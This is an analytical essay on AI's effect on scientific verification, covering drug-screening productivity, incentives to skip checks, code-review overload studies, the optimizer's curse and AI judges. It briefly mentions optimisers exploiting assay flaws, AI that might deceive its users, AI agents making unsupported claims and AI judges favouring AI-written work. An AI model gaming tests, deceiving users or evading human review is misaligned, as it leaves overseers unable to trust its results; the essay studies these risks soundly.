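Scannell and Bosley think that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in predictive validity (ρ) as noise, but treat a tenfold gain in throughput as a major advance. They point out that managers can easily count the compounds tested and report the number to their superiors, whereas any estimate of predictive validity is at best an educated guess. To measure it properly, researchers would have to give large numbers of drug candidates to people, including the ones that failed in the laboratory.

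The same difficulty makes the model hard to check against history. It shows that a small fall in predictive validity could have cancelled out enormous gains in throughput, but nobody has measured whether such a fall took place. Scannell and Bosley suggest that one did, because good tests led to effective drugs and companies then moved on to diseases with worse tests. Animal tests for high blood pressure, for example, predicted human results well, while laboratory models of advanced Alzheimer's are poor. They add that in the mid-twentieth century researchers tried relatively few drugs but often tested them directly on patients, which is slow but has very high predictive validity.

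### In defence of mass screening

Antibiotics were an unusually hard case, as Vallance's comparison of 7% with 80% suggests. In other fields, hits from high-throughput screens led to maraviroc for HIV, sitagliptin for diabetes and eltrombopag for low platelet counts.

Critics may also have judged too early. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a successful screen in 1998 might not have led to a medicine until the 2010s. McGee, an editor at a trade magazine, quotes managers who argued that about 15 years of investment in screening was only then starting to mature. One of them, David Burns of Abbott Laboratories, called screening part of the process and "not the panacea". These managers were defending their own departments, but yearly drug approvals roughly doubled after 2010.

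Scannell attributes most of that recovery to genetics. Researchers can now identify patients whose disease has a single genetic cause, and for those diseases they can build laboratory models that predict well. Many of the new drugs treat rare diseases, so the number of eligible patients per drug has fallen.

The decline before 2010 also has explanations unrelated to screening. Scannell considers the growing stock of cheap generic drugs arguably the most important. Once a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell an equally effective version for around a tenth of the original price, so a new drug for the same condition has to be better to be worth buying. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies therefore put their money into diseases that nobody has managed to treat well. Stricter ethical standards have also ended some productive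 methods of the 1950s and 1960s that would horrify people today.

The older approach of looking to natural products was not the answer everywhere either. *Natural product-derived compounds in clinical trials and drug approvals* identifies 58 drugs related to natural products launched between January 2014 and June 2025, out of 579 approvals worldwide, so about nine in ten new drugs came from elsewhere. Mass screening became a standard and useful tool, but it did not make drug development as a whole more productive.

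### How far the precedent applies to AI

In both cases, the later tests take more time and money than the early ones. Shaw described a screen of 22,000 samples from marine organisms, of which about 1,500 (7%) acted against microbes. Quick follow-up tests removed 80% of these because they had no specific effect, and further quick tests removed about half of the rest, leaving around 150. The team then had to grow each source again, separate the mixture and work out the structure of the active compound. Shaw said these steps always limited how fast the work could go. Very few compounds were worth taking further.

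Later stages are even slower. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases* says that making a few variations on one hit can take months when the chemistry is difficult. Vallance describes an antibacterial programme that GlaxoSmithKline started in 1998, in which several compounds had excellent early results but later raised concerns about damage to DNA, the liver or other organs. One compound from the programme, gepotidacin, won US approval in 2025, after 27 years. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials are approved, and failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug. An AI system that supplies more candidates without improving their odds of approval would add to those failures.

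Scannell applied this reasoning to AI and expected it to have a modest near-term effect on drug discovery. His reasons were that AI was advancing fastest in chemistry, which rarely held projects up, and that the data on poorly treated diseases were too unreliable to train good models. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so his forecast is weak evidence about what they can do now. But AI that designs better molecules still depends on laboratory models of disease that may not predict what happens in patients.

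In high-throughput screening, however, the backlog formed after the first assay. Robots made that assay cheap enough for a company to run on its whole library, and chemists then had to follow up the hits. With AI, the backlog can form before the first assay, as it could have with Claude's protein designs.

AI candidates also aren't a random sample of what chemists can make. In the search for compounds against the fungal enzyme, 0.7% of the library appeared active, and nearly a quarter of those hits were suspect, whereas 27% of Claude's binder designs bound. The two assays are too different for a close comparison, but the gap is large. In the model's terms, selecting candidates raises A/U before any laboratory test. Scannell and Bosley recognise that this matters but leave it out of their analysis, so their results don't show that better proposals are worthless. GlaxoSmithKline's antibacterial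 screens suggest that better proposals can help, since some of the screens might have succeeded with a library that contained the right compounds.

AI can also learn from results and change what it proposes next, as it does in a self-driving laboratory. In high-throughput screening, companies fixed the library in advance, so the failure of the first thousand compounds did not change the next thousand. Medicinal chemists have always learned from their hits, but slowly and by hand.

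However, the system learns to score well on the assay it is given. If GlaxoSmithKline had connected such a system to its enzyme screens, the company would probably have found much stronger enzyme blockers, but many of them still couldn't have entered a bacterium. A system that searches hard enough may even lower an assay's predictive validity by finding candidates that exploit the assay's flaws, as PAINS do. Feedback is most valuable when the assay already predicts the final outcome well.

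AI could also improve the tests themselves, which combinatorial chemistry could not do. For example, it could predict from laboratory data which compounds will harm the liver. In Scannell and Bosley's model, if such predictions raised ρ by even 0.1, they would often help more than having ten times as many candidates. Researchers would need reliable results from patients to train and check the AI, and those results come mostly from clinical trials.

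## Why organisations have reasons to skip checks

An untested candidate can do harm when someone treats it as if it had passed its test. *Skipping a check* means acting on an answer, or announcing it as established, without running an available test that would have been worth the time and money, counting the losses of everyone affected.

Acting without a test is *justified reliance*, not skipping, if the test would cost more than the losses it could be expected to prevent. A chemist who lets an AI system choose which of two solvents to try first doesn't need a separate study of that choice, because the reaction will soon show whether the solvent works. *Delay* also differs from skipping, because the candidate stays in the backlog and nobody acts on it or calls it true. Delay can still do harm, since patients can't benefit from a good drug while it waits for a test.

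### A rule for when to check

A test is worth running when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the test catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the test + cost of the delay

Suppose a company wants to sell a protective coating designed by an AI system. The coating has a 10% chance of failing in use, and a durability test would catch 80% of such failures. The test costs $50,000, and delaying the launch costs the company another $60,000. If a bad coating reaches the market, the company will lose $1 million in refunds and its customers will lose $4 million in damaged equipment.

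The test spares the company an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $80,000. Checking would cost it $110,000, so it saves money by skipping the test. If customers' losses are included, the test prevents an expected loss of $400,000 and is clearly worth running. The company would test only if an uncaught failure cost it at least $1.375 million, a little over a quarter of the combined loss.

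The rule omits some factors, such as the loss when a test rejects a good product. If this test wrongly failed 5% of good coatings, each worth $1 million to the company, checking would cost a further $45,000 on average. The rule also assumes that the company will act on a bad result.

### What pushes the decision towards skipping

Competition raises the cost of delay. In the example, the company would run the test if waiting cost it nothing, because $80,000 is more than $50,000. The $60,000 cost of waiting might represent a 10% chance that a rival launches first and takes $600,000 of business. Much of that is a loss only to the company, since customers can still buy the rival's coating. A company in a race can therefore judge a test too slow even when it would be well worth the wait for everyone else.

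There is good evidence of this effect in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective quality scores for each structure. The most promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race to publish was partly responsible. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

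Losing such a race is damaging but not ruinous. A separate study by the same researchers, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. AI could intensify these races if it suggests the same promising candidates to many laboratories at once.

Whoever decides whether to check also has less reason to do so when the losses fall on other people, as four-fifths of them do in the coating example. The Hinton laboratory in Massachusetts, which tested suspected drugs for criminal trials, is an extreme case that did not involve AI. According to the Boston Bar Association (2022), Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the laboratory, was extremely productive, and her colleagues came to believe that she was reporting more samples than anyone could properly test in the time available. The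 laboratory closed in 2012. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions because of her misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General. The laboratory got the extra output, but much of the harm fell on the people who had been convicted.

Dookhan committed crimes, which is very different from a manager deciding that a test costs too much. But when the Inspector General's office announced its findings in 2014, it also blamed chronic managerial negligence, poor training and a lack of professional standards. It found no other chemist who had intentionally falsified results.

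Rewards for announcing a result weaken the case for checking in another way. Suppose that the coating company gains $400,000 in new investment by announcing its discovery, and keeps the money even if the coating later fails. A test that catches the failure beforehand saves the company $1 million but costs it the $400,000. The left side of the rule becomes

chance wrong × chance caught × (loss − reward for announcing)

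which is now $48,000. The company would skip the $50,000 test even if it caused no delay. If the reward were larger than the company's own loss, the company would be better off not running a free test.

Scientists are often rewarded for publishing. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum argue that pressure to publish favours speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive whatever their effect on rigour. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 22% of US respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. They don't measure how many checks researchers skip.

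Overloading the checkers makes a test less effective and more costly. If hurried staff catch 20% of failures instead of 80%, the test prevents an expected loss of only $100,000, even counting customers' losses, which is less than its $110,000 cost. Queues add the cost of delay. Suppose each week of waiting costs $20,000, to society as well as to the company. A ten-week queue would raise the cost of checking to $310,000, still less than the $400,000 the test would save at the 80% catch rate. A fifteen-week queue would raise it to $410,000. Going ahead without the test would then be justified reliance, and the mistake would have been the earlier failure to build enough testing capacity.

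Past successes lower the estimated chance of error. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance that the next answer is wrong is 1/(n + 2) after n correct answers in a row, if nothing else is known. After eight correct answers it is 10%, as in the example. After 40 it is about 2.4%, and the test would prevent an expected loss of only about $95,000 for everyone combined, so dropping it could be sensible.

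That reasoning fails if nobody confirmed the 40 answers. An organisation that has stopped testing will hear of few errors and may mistake that for a good record. The reasoning also fails if the next question is harder than the earlier ones. New findings, for example, were harder for the AI system that assigned functions to *E. coli* proteins.

### Cheap production and scarce verification

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that pressures like these will affect the whole economy. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

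checker's wage × time until the outcome is known / checker's experience

Firms hand a task to AI when that is cheaper than paying a person. For many such tasks, checking the work will cost more than the firm has budgeted for it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms gain by using AI without checking its work.

Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because it is hard to add human checkers. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs leaves fewer experts later. Experts who correct an AI system also produce the data that trains it to replace them. Using AI to check AI would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may miss the same errors.

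They describe a firm's choice of how much to verify as minimising

spending on verification + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)N

Here N is the amount of work AI does, s is the share of it the firm verifies, τ is how closely the AI follows human intentions, and ℓ is how much of the resulting harm the firm bears. The formula resembles the decision rule, with 1 − τ in place of the chance of error. Firms verify more when they bear more of the harm or use more AI, and less when they trust the AI more. If they bear almost none of the harm, their spending on verification falls to the lowest feasible level. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use for free, so each firm has another reason to check too little.

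This part of the argument is persuasive, and depends only on the assumption that firms don't pay for all the harm they cause. The larger claim, that AI will keep producing more than people can verify, depends on more debatable assumptions.

Verification is scarce in the model partly by definition. Once a check produces a clear measurement, such as whether a program passes a test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as ordinary work that AI can make cheap, so only judgement that nobody can yet measure counts as verification. Laboratory assays don't fit this division. The binding test that Adaptyv ran on Claude's protein designs gave a clear measurement, but more computing power would not have produced the proteins any sooner. The model's formula includes the time until an outcome is known, but divides it by the checker's experience. An experienced biologist may correctly predict how a cell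 culture will turn out, but verifying the prediction still requires waiting for the cells.

In the model, unverified work also adds nothing to output, even if the AI follows human intentions perfectly and its unchecked work therefore does no harm. But an unchecked answer with a 90% chance of being right can be very useful, especially when errors are easy to fix. Biologists, for example, get a lot of use out of protein databases whose entries are mostly untested.

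In Catalini and colleagues' core model, wages and verification budgets stay fixed while computing power grows without limit, so AI output almost inevitably outgrows the capacity to check it. In an extension where firms choose their own budgets, those that use more AI also spend more on verification, which could slow or even stop the growth of this gap. The model allows AI to make checking cheaper, but assumes a large penalty for shared errors without estimating its size.

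Their example of protein folding, the prediction of a protein's shape, also seems wrong for laboratory science. They list it as a task where checking the answer is easy, but Aiken and colleagues describe determining a structure in the laboratory as unpredictable, because researchers must rely on indirect measurements under artificial conditions.

### What happened when AI flooded code review

Software teams had to deal with large amounts of AI output before most laboratories did, and they keep detailed records. A developer usually submits a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague is supposed to review before the change is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output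 within a year, and the company did not limit how much they could use the AI tools.

By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

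This supports the claim that overload degrades human checking. Reviewers had not become lazier, since the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests grew so much that, although people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, roughly nine times as many had no human review.

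Reviewers were also no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the AI reviewers caught as many errors as people had, the company was right to rely on them. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so less careful checking could also keep reverts down. The measures also miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, as He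 and colleagues say. They find no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but cannot rule out a slower one.

Code review has also become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, much as they had before, but the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers had too much to review, although some of the code classed as human may have involved undetected AI use.

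*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI help received no explicit review before teams closed them. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

Overload may also lead teams to adopt AI reviewers. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest this, though the paper's survey data cannot establish cause. In the survey, 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which added a new kind of checking to their work even as they handed over some of their existing checks.

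### Code that never ships

An overloaded team can also let work wait. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%.

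Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, limit the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra AI output is a poor substitute for human work. If the two had equal weight at some stage, doubling AI's output alone would raise what that stage produces by 21%, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

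This suggests that overloaded teams don't simply stop checking, since releases would probably have risen much more if they had approved everything. But the study doesn't separate the effect of review from that of the other work that goes into a release, and developers may have written a lot of code that was never worth releasing. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

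Together, the software studies show that code is getting less human review and that finished output lags far behind the amount of code. They don't show that the reduced review has let more errors through.

### From code to laboratories

The reassuring part of this evidence is the least likely to apply to laboratories. An AI reviewer can read a whole program and often run it within seconds, which is software's equivalent of an experiment. An AI reviewing a proposed drug has only a description of the molecule and must predict what it will do in the body. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI may lose little in software, but replacing an assay with an AI's opinion removes the verification.

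Errors in code are also easier to undo. A team can often reverse a bad change within minutes of noticing it, but a drug company may need years of further work to discover that it chose the wrong compound. Laboratory tests also cost more and take longer than reading a pull request, which makes the right side of the decision rule larger and the temptation to skip the tests stronger.

Drug regulators require evidence from trials before a company can sell a new medicine, however confident the company is in its AI. Organisations can skip checks more easily when nobody outside requires them, such as when a laboratory chooses which compound to develop or reports what a protein probably does. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, where generative AI use is most advanced.

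### Little direct evidence from laboratories

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. For a few months, the paper seemed to show how AI affects the output of industrial scientists. It claimed that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, The Decoder reports. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited the paper, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

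MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Those figures are therefore not evidence about AI in materials research. The paper had spread widely before any journal accepted it, so many readers had relied on a result that no referee had approved.

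There is very little direct evidence that laboratories skip checks on AI's answers. None of the studies described here measures how often laboratories act on an AI's answer without a test they would once have run. Surveyed scientists report spending a lot of time checking AI's output, which suggests that many still take checking seriously, but their reports don't show which experiments they left out. The case that AI is leading laboratories to skip tests rests mainly on the incentives, what happened in software and the effects of races in structural biology.

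Skipped tests are also hard to count, because a false record can look just like a real one. Even at the Hinton laboratory, the Inspector General's 15-month investigation concentrated on allegations that Dookhan had added drugs to samples. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2016), a civil liberties group, noted that the investigation's report mentioned "dry labbing", the falsification of test results, only once. To measure skipping directly, researchers would need to record which AI answers a laboratory acted on and which usual tests it left out, then run the missing tests.

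## Relying on AI answers without testing them

To decide whether to act on an untested answer, an organisation needs to know how often such answers are wrong. It can estimate this from tested answers to similar questions. The AI system's stated confidence also helps if it has matched earlier test results. The organisation and everyone else affected must also be able to bear the loss if the answer is wrong.

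### What justified reliance requires

Showing that an AI system's answers are reliable takes a longer track record than most people expect. If all ten tested answers were right, the true success rate could still be as low as 69%. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give this limit for their own ten-run experiments in *WingBench*. Showing that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong would take several hundred correct answers in a row, and few AI systems in science have a record of that size. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (2024) covers 318 drug-discovery projects, but Atomwise, the company that wrote it, was assessing its own software.

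When an AI model's answers have been tested on some questions, the similarity of those questions to the new ones matters as much as their number. In WingBench, optimisation programs and AI agents designed aircraft wings. A learned model could estimate a wing's performance in about a second. The test was a detailed airflow simulation, which took about 30 hours of processor time and often failed to give a result. The learned model was trained only on designs for which the simulation worked, and it often predicted strong results for designs on which the simulation failed.

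Yang and colleagues also trained models to predict these failures. On designs from the original collection, the models scored 0.65 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On designs the optimisers proposed, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, so some models did worse than guessing. A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is physically impossible, and no one built any of these wings. But the same problem can arise whenever an organisation tests an AI system on ordinary candidates and then relies on it for the unusual ones a search finds.

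An AI system is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration lets an organisation decide case by case whether to test an answer. In the earlier coating example, the $110,000 test was worth running, counting everyone's interests, if the chance of failure was above 2.75%. If a calibrated system put that chance at 1% for one coating and 10% for another, only the second would be worth testing.

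But calibration is not enough. If 1% of candidates work, a system that gives every candidate a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing between them.

How much loss is tolerable depends on what the organisation does with the AI's answer. A wrong prediction about which compound to test first wastes one assay, but a drug programme built on the same prediction can waste years. Reliance is safest when a later step would expose the error before it did much harm. An organisation deciding whether to rely on an answer also has to count other people's losses, which a firm has reasons to ignore. A good track record is much weaker evidence of reliability if the AI might be deceiving its users.

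### When few candidates are true

An AI filter, like the assay in the earlier base-rate example, can look accurate and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose an AI system filters 100,000 candidates, 1% of which have the wanted property. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true candidates it passes, is 80%, and its *specificity*, the share of false candidates it rejects, is 95%. It passes 800 of the 1,000 true candidates but also 4,950 of the 99,000 false ones, so only about 14% of the 5,750 candidates on its list are true.

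The same filter does much better or worse at other base rates:

| Base rate | True candidates passed | False candidates passed | Share of the list that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The number of false candidates on the list hardly changes, because nearly all the candidates are false to begin with. For half the list to be true at a base rate of 0.1%, a filter with the same sensitivity could pass only 0.08% of the false candidates, or about one-sixtieth as many.

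Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. If a developer tests the filter on a collection in which half the candidates are true, 94% of those it passes will be true. In a real search, where one candidate in a hundred is true, that percentage will be much lower.

A list that is 14% true has about six false candidates for every true one, so it is still worth acting on in full if one success outweighs six failures. That is easily the case when acting means running a cheap assay, since the filter has raised the hit rate from 1% to 14%, but very unlikely when it means giving the compound to patients. At a base rate of 0.1%, one success has to outweigh 62 failures.

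### The optimizer's curse

Organisations usually act on the candidates with the highest scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an option chosen this way will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates have no overall bias. A score can be high because the candidate is good or because the estimate was too high by chance, and picking the highest score favours both good candidates and overestimated ones.

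The effect is clearest when the options are all equally good. Suppose that each is worth exactly zero, so any apparent value is error, and that the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three options will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options. With 1,000 options the figure is 3.2, and with 100,000 it is 4.4.

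The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22. Smith and Winkler explained in a 2007 correction that their simulation contained an error, which a consultant had pointed out to them.

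For larger pools, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that applies when true values and errors both follow bell curves:

average overstatement of the top candidate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, which equals the square of the predictive validity, ρ. The last term, κ, is how many standard deviations above the average the best of the pool is expected to be.

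If h² is 0.5 and σ is 10 points, the best of 100 candidates will score about 25 points above average but actually be only 12.5 points better than average. The best of 100,000 will score about 44 points above average and be 22 points better. The larger pool therefore produces a better candidate with a more inflated score, which is a reason to distrust the score rather than to search less.

That conclusion depends on the errors being of similar size for every candidate. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay gave a counterexample with boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of these labels is 60. A tenth box holds 50 coins and has a reliable label. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

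Something similar happens in drug discovery. *Docking* programs predict how well a molecule will fit into a protein, and chemists use them to search virtual libraries of molecules that nobody has made yet. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that the best scores kept improving as libraries grew towards billions of molecules, but that the very top of the list filled with molecules that scored well only because of flaws in the program. In a search of 1.3 billion molecules for one receptor, the program had given more than 98% of the top 100 an incorrect chemical form.

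Lyu and colleagues use arithmetic to explain why flawed molecules can fill the top of the ranking as libraries grow. If a flaw affects one molecule in 100,000, a library of a million contains ten such molecules, while a library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the top 100 many times over. The flawed molecules almost disappeared below the top 100,000, so a chemist who also chose from further down the list would avoid many of them.

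Larger libraries still seem to help overall. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of seven million, though the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other comparisons that also support using larger libraries. In such campaigns, chemists make and test the molecules they select, so a flawed one wastes an assay. Someone who relied on the top-ranked molecules without testing them could end up with almost all flawed ones.

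Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the value the analyst would have expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is noisier. In the example with 100 candidates, a score 25 points above average becomes an estimate 12.5 points above average. This removes the expected disappointment if the analyst has the right starting expectation and knows how noisy the scores are. Readers of Muehlhauser's essay objected that analysts often have neither, and past tests are the best source of both.

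Few researchers seem to correct for the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed 53 papers and found that they usually judged a decision by a model's own predictions. Only a tiny fraction corrected for the curse, and seven cited the calibration of their predictions.

### Hypotheses that experts rated

A hypothesis often comes without a reliable score, so scientists have to judge it by reading it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the scientific puzzle from each one, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses, and had 26 AI models propose answers. They then asked the authors to rate five of the AI hypotheses about their own puzzle, and 6,749 scientists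 returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

Every model proposed null hypotheses, which say that an expected effect is absent, far less often than the human authors did. This is a serious weakness when most candidates are false, because "no effect" is then usually the right answer. Bao and colleagues attribute this gap to the training data. Journals publish few negative results, and much of what researchers know about failure stays in notebooks and conversations.

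The wider literature may show the same trend. Among 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share without any null statement rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove that AI caused the rise.

The scientists had biases too. How probable a hypothesis seemed affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty did, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for rated quality.

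The ratings are opinions, though they came from people who knew the question unusually well. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study doesn't show how many were true. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3, are much weaker than current ones, which may propose null hypotheses more often.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to test ideas for improving how language models respond to prompts, and randomly assigned one idea to each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that other experts had given the ideas alone.

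Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness on a scale of 1 to 10, and the human ideas scored 4.8. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. Overall scores fell by 2.0 points for AI ideas and 0.6 for human ideas. Scores for AI ideas fell more on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead was not significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment shows that the AI ideas had been overrated, but not that they were worse.

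The reviewers' comments suggest why. Experts who read only the proposal often assumed that the method would work, and they rarely noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. AI ideas also tended to include expensive studies with human participants. The researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring in six cases, but excluding those cases did not change the result.

Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is the most worrying finding for an organisation that selects ideas by reading them. In the terms of Scannell and Bosley's model, expert reading had low predictive validity. The evidence comes from 43 small projects in one branch of AI research and from a model released in 2024, so the size of the gap may be quite different in chemistry or with current models. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026),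 a survey that covers work up to June 2026, still lists ideas that weaken once implemented among the common failures of AI research systems.

### A second AI as the judge

Expert review is also slow, and researchers who build idea-generating systems often have another AI do it. An AI judge can read thousands of candidates overnight and is good for catching errors that can be found by reading alone. For example, it could have flagged that some functions predicted for *E. coli* proteins already belonged to other proteins.

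A judge adds more when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. Suppose a judge with the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens the list of 5,750 candidates, of which 800 are true. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it keeps 640 true candidates and about 248 false ones, raising the share that is true from 14% to 72%.

Now suppose that half of the 4,950 false candidates fool both systems for the same reason. The judge passes all 2,475 of those and about 124 of the rest, so the share of passed candidates that are true rises to only 20%. Adding more judges that make the same mistake would not remove any of the 2,475.

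AI models are likely to share errors because they learn from much the same text. In Bao and colleagues' study, AI judges strongly favoured AI-written hypotheses when rating novelty. Their ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale, and they seldom gave the very low scores that scientists often gave. The correlation between an AI judge's ratings and the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35.

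When Bao and colleagues showed AI judges two hypotheses and asked which was better, the judges agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed their choices. Human reviewers of the same conference papers also agreed with one another on only 61% of such comparisons. A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better than 61%, but it learned to predict what scientists think of an idea, which Si and colleagues' results suggest can be a poor guide to how well the idea works.

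The quality of AI judges also varies greatly between tasks, and AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and neglect novelty, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). In tests reported in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (2026), AI agents working through scientific problems made claims without any supporting evidence in 53% of the tasks, and successfully used contradictory evidence to change their answers only 26% of the time.

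An organisation can measure what a judge adds by testing some of the candidates that the first system passed and counting how many of the false ones the judge rejects. Trying the judge on randomly chosen wrong answers would overstate its value, because the first system has already removed the easy ones. A judge is more likely to help if it uses a different method from the first system. Lyu and colleagues suggest rescoring the top molecules with a second docking formula, which would also have flaws, but perhaps different ones. Even a very good judge only makes another prediction, since it has no new measurement of the candidate.

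### GNoME's list of crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published a list of crystals predicted by GNoME, an AI system that searches for new inorganic compounds. In *Nature*, the company announced the "discovery" of 2.2 million structures and described them as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Its list of the structures it considered most stable had 384,870 entries.

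"Stable" here described the result of a calculation. GNoME proposed structures, and physics software estimated whether each would have less energy at absolute zero than any combination of competing compounds. This is a reasonable way to find compounds worth making, but the announcement and the press described the results as finished discoveries. 404 Media's headline, *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*, repeated the claim, although the article reported that outside researchers thought the work was oversold. Google DeepMind also added more than 2,000 of the structures to the Materials Project, a public database used by chemists.

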